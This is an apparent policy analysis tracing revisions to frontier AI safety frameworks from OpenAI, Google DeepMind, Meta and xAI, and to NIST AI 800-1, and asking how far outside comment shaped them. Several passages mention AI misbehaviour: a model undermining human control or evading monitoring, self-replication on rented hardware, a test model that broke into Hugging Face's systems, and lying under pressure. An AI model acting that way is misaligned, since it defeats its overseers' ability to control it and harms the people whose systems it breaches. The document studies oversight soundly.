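| Set more detailed and ambitious security goals | A list of required practices for high-capability models, which does not specify which attackers they must stop | Partly |
| Explain how mitigations work at the high and critical levels | Many examples for high, none yet for critical | Partly |
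| Publish test results when possible | A promise to publish results for major deployments, with redactions | Yes |
| Explain what makes a test a good guide to risk | Automated tests backed by deeper studies, with few criteria for judging a test | Partly |
| Explain how to deal with later improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning | Test results count as a lower bound, and OpenAI reassesses its tests as techniques improve | Yes |

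Some of these verdicts are debatable. On the last item, SaferAI mentioned Anthropic's practice of testing every three months as a possible model, but OpenAI set no interval. The table lists the suggestion as adopted because SaferAI mainly asked for an explanation.

The biological thresholds moved in the opposite direction from the one SaferAI wanted. The beta rated a model high if it helped an expert develop any novel threat, and critical if it enabled anyone to create a known one. OpenAI dropped both clauses in version 2, which defines the high level by whether a model increases existing dangers and the critical level by whether it introduces new ones. A model that helps an expert create a weak novel threat may therefore meet neither definition. The beta included such models because they give early warning of something worse, and OpenAI did not explain why it had stopped relying on that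 warning.

Seven of the ten suggestions therefore have at least a partial counterpart, but this is weak evidence that SaferAI influenced the text. Most of the seven ask OpenAI to explain something or add detail, which almost any careful revision of a beta would do. The clearest match, on publishing results, may only describe what OpenAI was already doing. The company wrote in its 2023 summary that it planned to share updates externally. Its announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists six releases, starting with GPT-4o, with which the company had already published findings.

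If OpenAI had followed SaferAI's advice closely, it would probably have kept the features SaferAI praised. Version 2 still allows the board to reverse decisions, but it drops the commitment to test after every doubling of effective compute and puts less emphasis on drills. In the change log, OpenAI attributes the reduced emphasis on drills to a preference for continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards, but it doesn't mention the dropped testing commitment. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI observes that new reasoning methods can unlock abilities with less training than before, which would make compute a worse guide to when to test. It doesn't connect this observation to dropping the commitment.

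OpenAI's new way of judging mitigations is a more impressive match with outside criticism. Under the beta, OpenAI would run the same capability tests on a model before and after adding safeguards. In the change log, it called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of how well each safeguard works. At least three outsiders had already criticized the approach in public. Zvi had worried that OpenAI would adjust a model until it technically passed, SaferAI had warned about this kind of gaming, and the reader with six recommendations had asked OpenAI to rule it out. But OpenAI's staff had spent sixteen months applying the method and might well have discovered the flaw themselves.

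OpenAI followed the rest of the six recommendations less closely. It added a list of security practices and a long appendix of possible safeguards, which it says are illustrations and not a checklist. It did not add levels for general intelligence or give anyone a new veto, and it kept the beta's remark that the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

### From "all software projects" to "many" systems

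A commenter proposed replacement wording for one threshold, which allows a closer comparison. In the beta, a model was critical for cybersecurity if, with the help of tools, it could do either of two things without human guidance. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The relevant wording is below.

| Text | First route to critical | Second route to critical |
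|---|---|---|
| Beta, December 2023 | Develop zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" |
| Zvi's proposal | Replace "all" with "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of" | Add "many" before "hardened targets" |
| Version 2, April 2025 | Develop zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | No change |

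Zvi objected that a model which met the original definition could potentially take control of "our civilization", so OpenAI should stop well before that point. Version 2 partly addresses this objection by lowering the threshold from breaking into all software to breaking into many critical systems, which plenty of less capable models could do.

OpenAI used the word "many" in the first route, but Zvi had suggested it for the second, which OpenAI left unchanged. For the first route, he wanted the threshold to be a share of all software, whereas OpenAI specified a kind of system. A model that could exploit most ordinary software projects but hardly any hardened critical systems would therefore be critical under Zvi's wording but not under the first route in version 2. A model that specialized in the control systems of power stations and banks would be critical only under OpenAI's wording.

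OpenAI could have arrived at its wording in several other ways. The reader who withdrew praise for the beta had quoted the same threshold as an example of one that sounded too high. Someone may have made the point privately. OpenAI's own testers would also have had good reason to object, because nobody can test a model on all software. In version 2, OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure, and a threshold about "all" software fits that principle badly.

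Scholars who compare manuscripts face a similar problem, because two scribes may each get a reading right independently. They therefore look for shared errors and oddities that two people are unlikely to produce separately. Version 2 contains none of the distinctive parts of Zvi's proposal, and the word "many" is far too common to be evidence of borrowing.

In its column on associated risks, version 2 still explains the critical threshold by the danger of a model that can find and execute exploits "for all software", in nearly the same sentence as the beta's rationale. OpenAI seems to have narrowed the definition and left the old explanation in place, although it may have kept the explanation deliberately as a description of the worst case. None of the change log's twelve entries mentions the definition's new wording.

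The edit may have affected a major decision. When OpenAI designated Astra as critical in September 2026, it referred to "many well-protected systems", wording that closely follows the first route in version 2. OpenAI did not claim that Astra could exploit all software. Under the beta, Astra might have qualified as critical only by the second route, if it could carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

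### How OpenAI explained version 2

OpenAI gave four general reasons for the revision. It expected models to soon be capable enough to need serious safeguards, which take longer to plan than tests. The company was releasing models more often, so it needed tests it could run quickly. More developers were building frontier models, and OpenAI wanted to share its latest thinking with them. After a year of experience, it also felt more confident about which risks to prioritize.

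OpenAI explained some individual changes more precisely. It removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in how it used the framework. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI could not study the risk fully by itself. It split autonomy into separate risks because self-improvement needed different tests from survival and replication outside the company's control. It also explained why persuasion no longer belonged in the framework.

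OpenAI gave these reasons when it made the change, but not in reply to the comments. It did not disclose how many comments it had received, summarize them or identify any that it had declined to follow. For example, SaferAI and Zvi had both asked it to put outsiders on the Safety Advisory Group, but the group stayed internal. OpenAI may have wanted to protect confidential information or keep responsibility within the company, or it may never have discussed the idea. Under notice and comment, an agency would probably have had to answer such a proposal.

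In its announcement, OpenAI thanked "external researchers and industry peers" for "invaluable insights" and credited what it had learned from outside experts, but named none of them. It may have been thanking SaferAI and the other commenters, or only people who advised it privately.

OpenAI was more specific about other developers' policies. In two footnotes to version 2, it wrote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its five criteria for choosing which risks to track. Meta had published that framework ten weeks earlier, so OpenAI was still revising its text in February 2025. The footnote about Meta is the clearest evidence of outside influence in the document because it identifies both a provision and a source. The footnote about Anthropic is less definite, since "parallels" could describe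 either borrowing or coincidence.

OpenAI's 2023 beta similarly recognized other organizations for publishing responsible scaling policies, and linked to ARC Evals' September 2023 post. The Federation of American Scientists considered the beta structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline. The link shows that OpenAI knew of the post before publishing the beta, but not that the post determined the beta's structure.

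### The rewrite of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, the company thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The December 2023 date is surprising because OpenAI had revised the text heavily in April 2025, although version 2 does keep some of the beta's wording.

Before the announcement, OpenAI had found that it could not rule out a critical cyber capability in Astra. During testing, another of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that OpenAI regarded the changes as part of a wider tightening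 of standards as its models improved, and not solely as a response to the breach.

OpenAI introduced new monitoring before it changed the framework's text. The monitoring checks every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, as saying that staff could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements. Such statements help explain why the next version may contain stricter rules on monitoring.

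In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the critical level. It also committed to halting further development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI classified Astra as critical on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, the update was not ready, and its post still linked to the April 2025 framework. The post also discussed the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI may have met its condition for continuing development, but it did so outside the framework.

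It is also unclear who is writing the new text. The beta had made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July, but OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained.

OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by the end of November 2026. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its safety measures that covers models from training to release.

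Outsiders have had a larger part in examining OpenAI's models than in rewriting its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a plan for government agencies and independent safety organizations to test Astra's cyber abilities before its release. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says they will begin with the alignment of models and the safeguards on them during training and internal use. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

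These assessors may well find that a threshold is unclear or a safeguard is inadequate, and OpenAI could use their findings in the new framework. There is no public sign that it has asked them, or anyone else outside the company, to comment on a draft, though it may have done so privately. California's SB 53, which was not yet in force when OpenAI issued version 2, will require the company to publish a justification for any material change to its framework, but not to disclose who advised it.

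## Provisional policies from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI told readers through its beta label that the policy would change, and it gave them an address for feedback. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also described their first policies as unfinished, but none of them appears to have provided a way to comment on the text. xAI came closest, by asking researchers for better tests.

| First policy | Company's description | Main gap | Public invitation |
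|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "Beta" | Finished tests | Comments by email |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Exploratory" | Which protections each threshold requires | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | "First iteration" | Numerical measures of how much a model helps an attacker | None found |
| xAI, February 2025 | "Draft" | Final thresholds, and coverage of models already in development | Better tests, with no address |

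A specific excuse can be useful because readers can check later whether the company filled the gap. But it doesn't produce outside comments that readers can compare with the next version.

### Google DeepMind's list of unfinished work

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had seven capability thresholds covering autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The company called the framework "exploratory" and said it was "piloting this initial version". It aimed to have the framework in operation by early 2025, whereas OpenAI's beta had applied from the first day.

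Google DeepMind described five levels of security for model weights and four levels of deployment safeguards, but did not specify which level a model would need at each threshold. This was the largest gap, because the policy's core promise was to apply protections when a model reached a threshold. Google DeepMind committed to working this out later. It also listed other unfinished work, which readers can compare with later versions.

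| Unfinished in May 2024 | What Google DeepMind did later |
|---|---|
| Match thresholds to protections | Recommended a security level for each threshold and adopted a standard procedure for approving deployment, February 2025 |
| Cover AI systems that act against people | Added an exploratory approach in February 2025 and firmer commitments in April 2026 |
| Consider chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Included them by September 2025 |
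| Decide when to alert outside bodies | Stated an aim to tell governments about unmitigated, material risks to public safety |
| Explore how to involve independent third parties | Still planned to involve outsiders only "where required or appropriate" in April 2026 |

Google DeepMind made the least visible progress on involving outsiders. In its 2024 framework, it thanked METR for its expertise on responsible capability scaling but did not identify any provision that METR had influenced. It also cited the British government's guidance, ARC Evals' post, and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) looked forward to refining the framework with others in industry, academia and government, but gave no address, deadline or list of questions. The framework did name the eight people who had developed it,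 so critics knew whom to contact.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for its revisions

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025). The company's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), credits work with unnamed experts and explains one major change. In 2024, the company had described a safety case, a reviewable argument that a model's risks are acceptably low, only for a higher level of deployment safeguards. It now required one whenever a model reached a misuse threshold, because it believed that all critical capabilities "warrant this thorough mitigation process".

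Google DeepMind was less forthcoming about its threshold for AI research. In 2024, one example of a model that met the threshold was one that tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 replaced this with the doubling of AI progress that the company later dropped. The announcement of version 2.0 doesn't explain the change. The lower figure doesn't necessarily make the threshold stricter, because AI progress also depends on computing power and data, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress might not double the pace of AI progress.

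The company also dropped its autonomy threshold, which in 2024 covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind had explained that such a model might be especially hard to constrain if someone misused it. By version 3.0, autonomy was no longer a separate category of risk, and neither announcement mentions its removal. The drafters may have thought the new sections on AI research and loss of human control covered the danger, or they may have decided it was less urgent.

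In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said that version 3.0 drew on lessons from using earlier versions, but did not say what the lessons were. At the time, the version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contained only dates. The company improved on this in version 3.1, published in April 2026, by listing six changes. One entry explains that security was strengthened for several thresholds to protect models against insiders and non-state attackers. Most of the other entries describe a change without explaining it.

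The list also has omissions. Google DeepMind promised in version 3.0 to update the framework at least once a year, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires only a yearly review, which the company could complete without changing anything.

Another omission concerns the part of version 3.0 that still had the "exploratory" label. This section covered models that might undermine human control. It had two thresholds, which Google DeepMind called illustrative:

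- a model able to get around basic oversight
- a model that might undermine human control undetected even while people or software monitored its reasoning

The label had allowed Google DeepMind to publish both thresholds before it was ready to commit to either. In version 3.1, the company removed the label and kept the definition of the first threshold almost unchanged. It had previously said that it "may" monitor such models, and it now committed to assess their risks periodically and add safeguards where necessary. It removed the second threshold, for which its only safeguard had been further research. The list includes the merger of this section with the one on AI research, but not the removal of the threshold.

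### Meta's experts and threat scenarios

Meta (2025) called its Frontier AI Framework of 3 February a "first iteration" and expected to update it as the technology and its understanding of it developed. It said the science of testing was not yet robust enough to quantify definitively how much a model helps an attacker, so senior managers would make the final judgment with advice from experts.

Meta's thresholds depend on threat scenarios, which describe how someone could use a model to bring about a catastrophe. Meta described two steps for developing new ones:

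1. It holds workshops with experts, including outsiders "where relevant", to identify new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios.
2. It designs tests for them, again consulting outsiders where relevant.

Meta could follow this procedure without inviting an outsider to a particular workshop. It said its threat modelling drew on engagement with governments, outside experts and the wider AI community. Outsiders therefore probably influenced some of the scenarios in the framework, but Meta's statement doesn't show which ones, or whether they did so at a workshop.

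The framework summarizes the resulting scenarios. In one, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network and steals the company's most important secrets, without human help and for much less than criminals would charge. Meta withheld the detailed steps because it was still working out how to balance transparency with security. That is a good reason to withhold instructions that might help an attacker, but not the dates of the workshops, the number of outsiders present, or the scenarios that participants suggested and Meta rejected. Meta does not appear to have published a report of any workshop.

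Meta published four criteria for choosing which outcomes to include in its policy. An outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about with existing tools, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. A campaign of AI-written propaganda that slowly reduced trust in elections would probably fail the last criterion if governments had time to respond. The criteria are better evidence of Meta's intent than its references to experts, because they show why it might leave out a serious harm.

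According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*, Meta hoped that publishing its framework would help it work with other industry leaders to anticipate and reduce risks. Meta did not publish the framework as a request for comments.

The second version of Meta's policy, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the sentence about workshops and adds that for some risks the experts must include government officials. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta said it had evaluated its new model, Muse Spark, under an updated framework.

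The second version also has a broader test for dangerous models. In 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. It now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. If a rival's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta's model would not uniquely enable the attack, but it might still contribute substantially. Meta does not explain the change in the second version. An expert at a workshop or any reader of the first version could have pointed out the weakness in the old test.

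### xAI's two drafts

xAI published its draft on 10 February 2025, just in time for the Seoul deadline. The word "DRAFT" appears on every page. xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months" and would choose its tests and set its thresholds for misuse in a future version. In the meantime, it printed "X%" with an example beside it.

| Test | Example threshold | Score printed for comparison |
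|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best models |
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model |
| Lying under pressure | Below 50% | None |

The first three example thresholds are lower than the scores existing models had reached. xAI also wrote that safeguards were adequate only if Grok, its family of models, scored within the thresholds. It therefore probably meant scores with safeguards switched on, so that a model would lose points by refusing dangerous questions. Otherwise, a model that knew as much as GPT-4 would have failed. xAI did not explain the examples, but readers can infer this from the comparison scores it published.

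xAI invited "the AI research community to contribute better benchmarks" but gave no address or deadline. A researcher who knew of a better virology test could have responded to this invitation. Someone who objected to the draft's scope, or thought that 50% was too much lying, would have had no obvious way to say so.

Ten days later, xAI replaced the draft with a nearly identical one that corrected a heading number but kept the placeholders and the label "first draft iteration". The only substantive change was to when Grok could answer requests that carried a risk of mass violence. The original draft allowed answers only to vetted, highly trusted users, while the replacement also allowed them if the information was already easy to find, for example through an internet search.

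xAI gave no reason for the exception. The drafters may have thought that repeating public information added little risk, or someone may have complained that Grok would refuse ordinary questions about history or chemistry. The two explanations could lead to different decisions about a request to collect scattered public information into a usable plan.

### The scope clause and the Grok models

Both drafts also said that xAI expected the framework to apply to future models "not currently in development". The best evidence of which models this excluded comes from a data disclosure that xAI published ten months later with its framework of December 2025. It gives these approximate dates for the start of training:

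| Model | Training began | Released | In development on 10 February 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | September 2024 | February 2025 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | September 2024 | July 2025 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 | May 2025 | November 2025 | Probably not |

The drafts were xAI's only framework until 20 August 2025. Under the clause's ordinary meaning, they did not cover Grok 3 or Grok 4, so xAI released both models without a frontier safety policy that applied to them. xAI may still have tested the models and added safeguards, but outsiders had no published standard for judging what it did.

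xAI could argue that work on Grok 4 itself began later than September 2024. It did not define "in development", and the disclosure gives that month as the starting point for four models, several of which may have shared an early stage of training. A later start would make little practical difference, because most of the thresholds were still placeholders and xAI had said it would set them later.

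The clause also makes other sentences difficult to interpret. In the draft, xAI used "Grok" to mean only the future systems that the framework covered, but it also wrote, in the present tense, "We train Grok to robustly refuse" certain harmful requests. Under xAI's definition, this sentence describes models that the company had not begun to develop. The drafter probably forgot the definition and meant the existing Grok, but someone trying to hold xAI to the sentence in February 2025 could not be sure that it applied to any existing model.

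### The missed date and the August version

xAI's updated policy was due by 10 May 2025, three months after the original draft. On 14 May, Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI had missed the deadline, citing the watchdog group The Midas Project. Çelebi described the promised document as "finalized", but xAI had promised only an updated version.

In a literal sense, the draft of 20 February was already an updated version, but xAI repeated the three-month promise in it and so evidently still planned another. If the three months restarted with this second draft, the new deadline was 20 May, which xAI also missed.

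xAI (2025) published the next version on 20 August, more than three months after the original date. It did not mention the delay. It removed the draft label and the scope clause, so the framework now applied to Grok 4, which xAI had released about six weeks earlier. It also removed the invitation to contribute tests. xAI encouraged the public to comment on Grok's answers on the social network X, but not on the framework.

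The table follows several provisions through all the versions.

| Subject | February 2025 drafts | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure | Less than X%, "e.g. <50%" | Less than 1 in 2 | No number |
| Biology and chemistry | Example scores on public biology tests | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No number |
| Seeking power and resisting correction | Example scores | No threshold | No threshold |
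| Imminent threat of serious harm | xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement | xAI "may notify" law enforcement if warranted | xAI will send incident reports when the law requires |
| Deciding whether to release | Safeguards adequate only if scores are within the thresholds | Safeguards "may depend" on scores | Release only if xAI judges the risks acceptable |

The threshold for lying is the easiest to trace. It is based on a test called MASK, which compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. In February, xAI left a placeholder for the threshold and gave 50% as an example. In August, it adopted 50% as its limit, which a model that lied slightly less than half the time would meet.

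xAI did not explain the figure in either text. The placeholder may also have discouraged objections, since readers had little reason to criticize a number that xAI had not yet chosen.

The record of outside input is better for biology and chemistry. xAI identified five steps in making a weapon, such as acquiring materials, at which its models should not give substantial help. It credited NIST, RAND, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology, with helping to identify them. It also developed its set of restricted questions with SecureBio. These credits are more specific than Google DeepMind's and Meta's because they connect named outsiders to a particular provision. But xAI did not say who suggested the limit of 1 in 20, or why. At that limit, someone who asked twenty different restricted questions would get one answer on average.

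The headings in the last part of xAI's August version jump from 4 to 6 because xAI removed a section on identifying AI agents online, then renumbered two of the headings after it but not the third. This suggests that staff edited the February draft instead of starting again. They also changed "would" to "may" in all four steps for responding to an imminent threat, so the change was probably deliberate. A lawyer may have worried about promising too much, or staff may have wanted more discretion in an emergency.

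### Versions for California and Europe

xAI published its next version on 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, although the text carries the previous day's date. xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and stated that it complied with the law.

xAI had previously focused on misuse that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It then adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. There is no list of changes, but xAI quoted the statute in a footnote, which makes the source of the new wording clear.

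Another mistake shows that xAI again worked from the previous version. It left a footnote and page number from the August document in the middle of a sentence about a biology test.

The version of 30 June 2026 is much less like its predecessors. xAI (2026) organized it around the terms of the European Union's code of practice and removed both numerical limits and the passage crediting the four organizations with helping to identify the steps in making a weapon. The new text is firmer in some respects, because xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. xAI says it reviews "risk tiers" to make this judgment, but does not say what they are.

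xAI did not include a list of changes or any reasons. Removing the numerical limits looks like a material change, which SB 53 requires a company to justify publicly. xAI has also signed the safety chapter of the EU code, so it should have explained the changes to the AI Office, but the code does not require it to publish that explanation.

xAI's statement that its framework is provisional uses wording that Google DeepMind had published earlier. In 2024, Google DeepMind expected to add thresholds as it gained "experience and insights on the projected capabilities of future frontier models". By version 3.1, it was using those words to explain why its whole approach might change. xAI used them for the same purpose in June 2026, adding only "further" before "experience". The two companies also defined harmful manipulation in nearly identical terms, although xAI credited its terminology to the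 EU code. xAI may have copied Google DeepMind directly, or both passages may have reached it through an adviser or a template.

The borrowed sentence gives little indication of what xAI considered unfinished. The company's February 2025 draft was more informative because it marked the missing thresholds with an "X" and gave a date for the next version, which allowed The Midas Project to notice when that date had passed.

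## Drafts opened to comment: NIST guidance, the EU code of practice and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI asked for comments on its Preparedness Framework but doesn't appear to have published or answered them. Three other AI documents have fuller drafting records, although none had to go through the procedure for US regulations. The standards agency NIST took comments on two drafts of its guidance on misuse. The European Commission involved about a thousand participants in drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is not a frontier AI safety policy, but OpenAI surveyed the public about it and published the data.

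| | NIST AI 800-1 | EU code of practice | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | July 2024 | 14 November 2024 | 8 May 2024 |
| Who could comment | Anyone | Participants who had registered | Anyone, through a form; later, a recruited sample |
| How many did | More than 70 experts in the first round | About 1,000 participants, not all of whom sent comments | No figure for the form; more than 1,000 people in the survey |
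| Drafters' account of changes | Five headings | Explanations by the chairs | A list of proposals adopted, deferred or declined |
| Outcome | Second draft in January 2025, no final version | Final text on 10 July 2025 | Several revisions |

### Two rounds of comment at NIST

AI 800-1 gives developers voluntary advice on preventing misuse of their most capable models, for example to make biological weapons or break into computer networks. NIST's AI Safety Institute wrote it under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. When NIST announced the first draft in July 2024, it also issued final versions of three other AI publications whose drafts had appeared in April, so AI 800-1 seemed likely to be finished within months.

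NIST published its *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) in the Federal Register on 8 August. Anyone could comment by email, by post or through regulations.gov until 9 September. NIST welcomed suggestions on every part of the draft and asked five optional questions, including how to reflect differences in the way developers release their models.

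NIST promised to post all relevant comments that arrived on time and refused to accept confidential ones, so a developer with unpublished test results would have had to disclose them or leave them out of its comment. METR, by contrast, advises companies privately.

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) set a 15 March deadline for another round of comments on the same terms. Five days after the draft appeared, President Trump rescinded the order under which NIST had written it. NIST still left the comment period open, and organizations continued to respond, including CDT (2025), a nonprofit that works on civil rights in the digital age. NIST had some grounds for continuing, because the second draft also cited a statute and a national security memorandum from October 2024.

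The change of policy affected the public record. NIST had promised to post the comments in a docket on regulations.gov and on its own web page about the order, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. In January, that page linked to the agency's work under the order, including the first draft of AI 800-1 (NIST, 2025). It later contained little more than a notice that the order had been rescinded.

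For a related document on generative AI, NIST published a table of commenters with submission dates. The table includes Amazon, the evaluation organization Apollo Research and an anonymous commenter. NIST doesn't appear to have published such a table for AI 800-1, but several commenters posted their letters or summaries on their own websites, so readers can compare at least those requests with the second draft.

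### What NIST changed after the first round

The agency's account of the revision, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, credits feedback from "more than 70" experts in industry, academia and civil society. It lists five main updates:

- an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk
- two appendices applying the guidance to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons
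- more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists
- advice that developers of open models can use in proportion to their risks
- advice for other companies and organizations in the AI supply chain

NIST did not connect any of these updates to a particular commenter or identify a suggestion it had declined. It was already considering some of the subjects before the comments arrived, since two of the five questions in its August notice concerned how developers release models and the role of their partners in the supply chain. The comments may still have determined what NIST wrote on those subjects.

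The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter (2024) shows how hard it is to tell whether a comment caused a change. The Chamber asked NIST to clarify the responsibilities of those who fine-tune a model, and NIST's second draft added a supply chain section that covers companies adapting someone else's model. The Chamber also complained that the first draft was inconsistent with a report on open-weight models by the NTIA, another Commerce Department agency. That report relied heavily on the idea of marginal risk, so the second draft is closer to it. But the NTIA published its report within days of NIST's first draft, and NIST might have aligned the two without the Chamber's letter.

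Other requests partly match changes in NIST's second draft. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended reorganizing the seven objectives around a model's lifecycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept seven objectives in much the same order but added a diagram placing them in lifecycle stages. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after a model's release. NIST widened a practice on internal reporting so that developers would also handle concerns from the public. The think tank also wanted advice on systems in which several AI agents interact, which the main text of the second draft does not cover.

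SIIA, a software industry trade association, wanted NIST to recognize the limits of current methods for measuring misuse risk. It suggested labelling practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST's first draft had already defined its objectives as aspirational outcomes. In the second draft, NIST replaced "aspirational" with "target", which sounds firmer, but it accepted much of SIIA's point by acknowledging in a footnote that some of these outcomes might not be achievable given the state of the science.

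The AI Alliance, a group of companies and institutions that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, claimed less in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), writing only that several changes "aligned with" its earlier feedback. The more careful wording fits the evidence better, because more than 70 experts commented, some of them probably made the same suggestions, and NIST did not say whose comments had persuaded it.

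### The threshold that NIST dropped

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended that developers decide in advance how much misuse risk they would refuse to accept. They would set a threshold for each threat profile, a description of who might misuse a model, how, and with what result. The second draft (2025) replaced this recommendation. NIST's list of updates omits this change, the largest to its advice about thresholds.

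| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" | "Map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations" |
| What to document for Practice 2.1 | The thresholds | The method for choosing mitigations, and why they are adequate |
| Options when a deployment is too risky | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
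| Basis for approving a deployment | Risks are within the developer's "risk thresholds" | Risks are within the developer's "risk tolerances" |

The two versions would lead a developer to do different work. Suppose a developer worries that criminals could use its next model to shut down hospital networks. Under the July draft, it would set a limit on the acceptable risk of such an attack and later compare its estimate of the risk with that limit. Under the January draft, it would predict which hacking abilities the model might have and choose safeguards to match each one.

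Most company policies set thresholds for capabilities, because testers can observe what a model does more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack. NIST may therefore have been adapting its advice to what developers could carry out. SIIA's point about the limits of measurement would support that change, as would the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's difficulty in proposing numerical limits for Anthropic.

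The new practice also gives developers more freedom. A developer can list safeguards for each capability without identifying a risk that would still be too high with all of them in place. NIST still told developers to consider the risk in light of their tolerances, but no longer recommended that they define a threshold or record it. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to define such thresholds. NIST knew of those commitments when it dropped its own recommendation, because it mentioned them in the second draft as something developers might reflect in their transparency reports.

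The removal of "canceled" is weaker evidence of a change in policy. Elsewhere in the January draft, NIST still advised developers to adjust or halt development if they could not protect a dangerous model from unauthorized access, and it listed stopping development in an appendix of possible mitigations. A drafter could have cut the word because an indefinite delay has nearly the same effect, or someone may have asked NIST not to suggest that a developer might have to abandon a release. The rest of the letters might include such a request, but without a reply from NIST they would not show that it caused the edit.

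NIST also deleted its July suggestion that developers describe any internal and external experts who helped write their threat profiles, and what each did. A company that followed this advice would have supplied the information missing from Meta's references to its workshops. In the January draft, NIST asked developers to explain how they had selected the profiles, but not who had helped write them. It did not mention this deletion in its account of the revision either.

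NIST announced an update clarifying the importance of marginal risk, but its advice on the subject conflicts with some company policies. In both drafts, NIST advised developers to compare a model with the tools an attacker already has, including other AI models. A developer following that advice could count a rival's chatbot in the baseline, which OpenAI's biological threshold and Anthropic's first policy rule out. NIST did not say how it would answer Anthropic's fear of a race to the bottom.

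### A draft without a final version

NIST appears never to have finished AI 800-1. More than a year after the second comment period ended, NIST (2026) gave its advisory committee an overview of its AI work. The slides, dated 27 March, do not mention AI 800-1, although they cover three later documents in the same series: AI 800-2 on automated evaluations, AI 800-3 on the statistics of evaluations, and AI 800-4 on monitoring models after deployment. They also list planned guidelines on the security of AI agents and on preventing competitors from copying a model's abilities.

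New priorities may explain the omission. The AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST organized its presentation around the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST does not appear to have withdrawn AI 800-1 or said why it stopped work on it, so a developer that follows the January 2025 text is using a draft that NIST might have changed again. Agencies sometimes leave proposed regulations unfinished too, but those have no legal force, whereas developers can use voluntary advice even in draft form.

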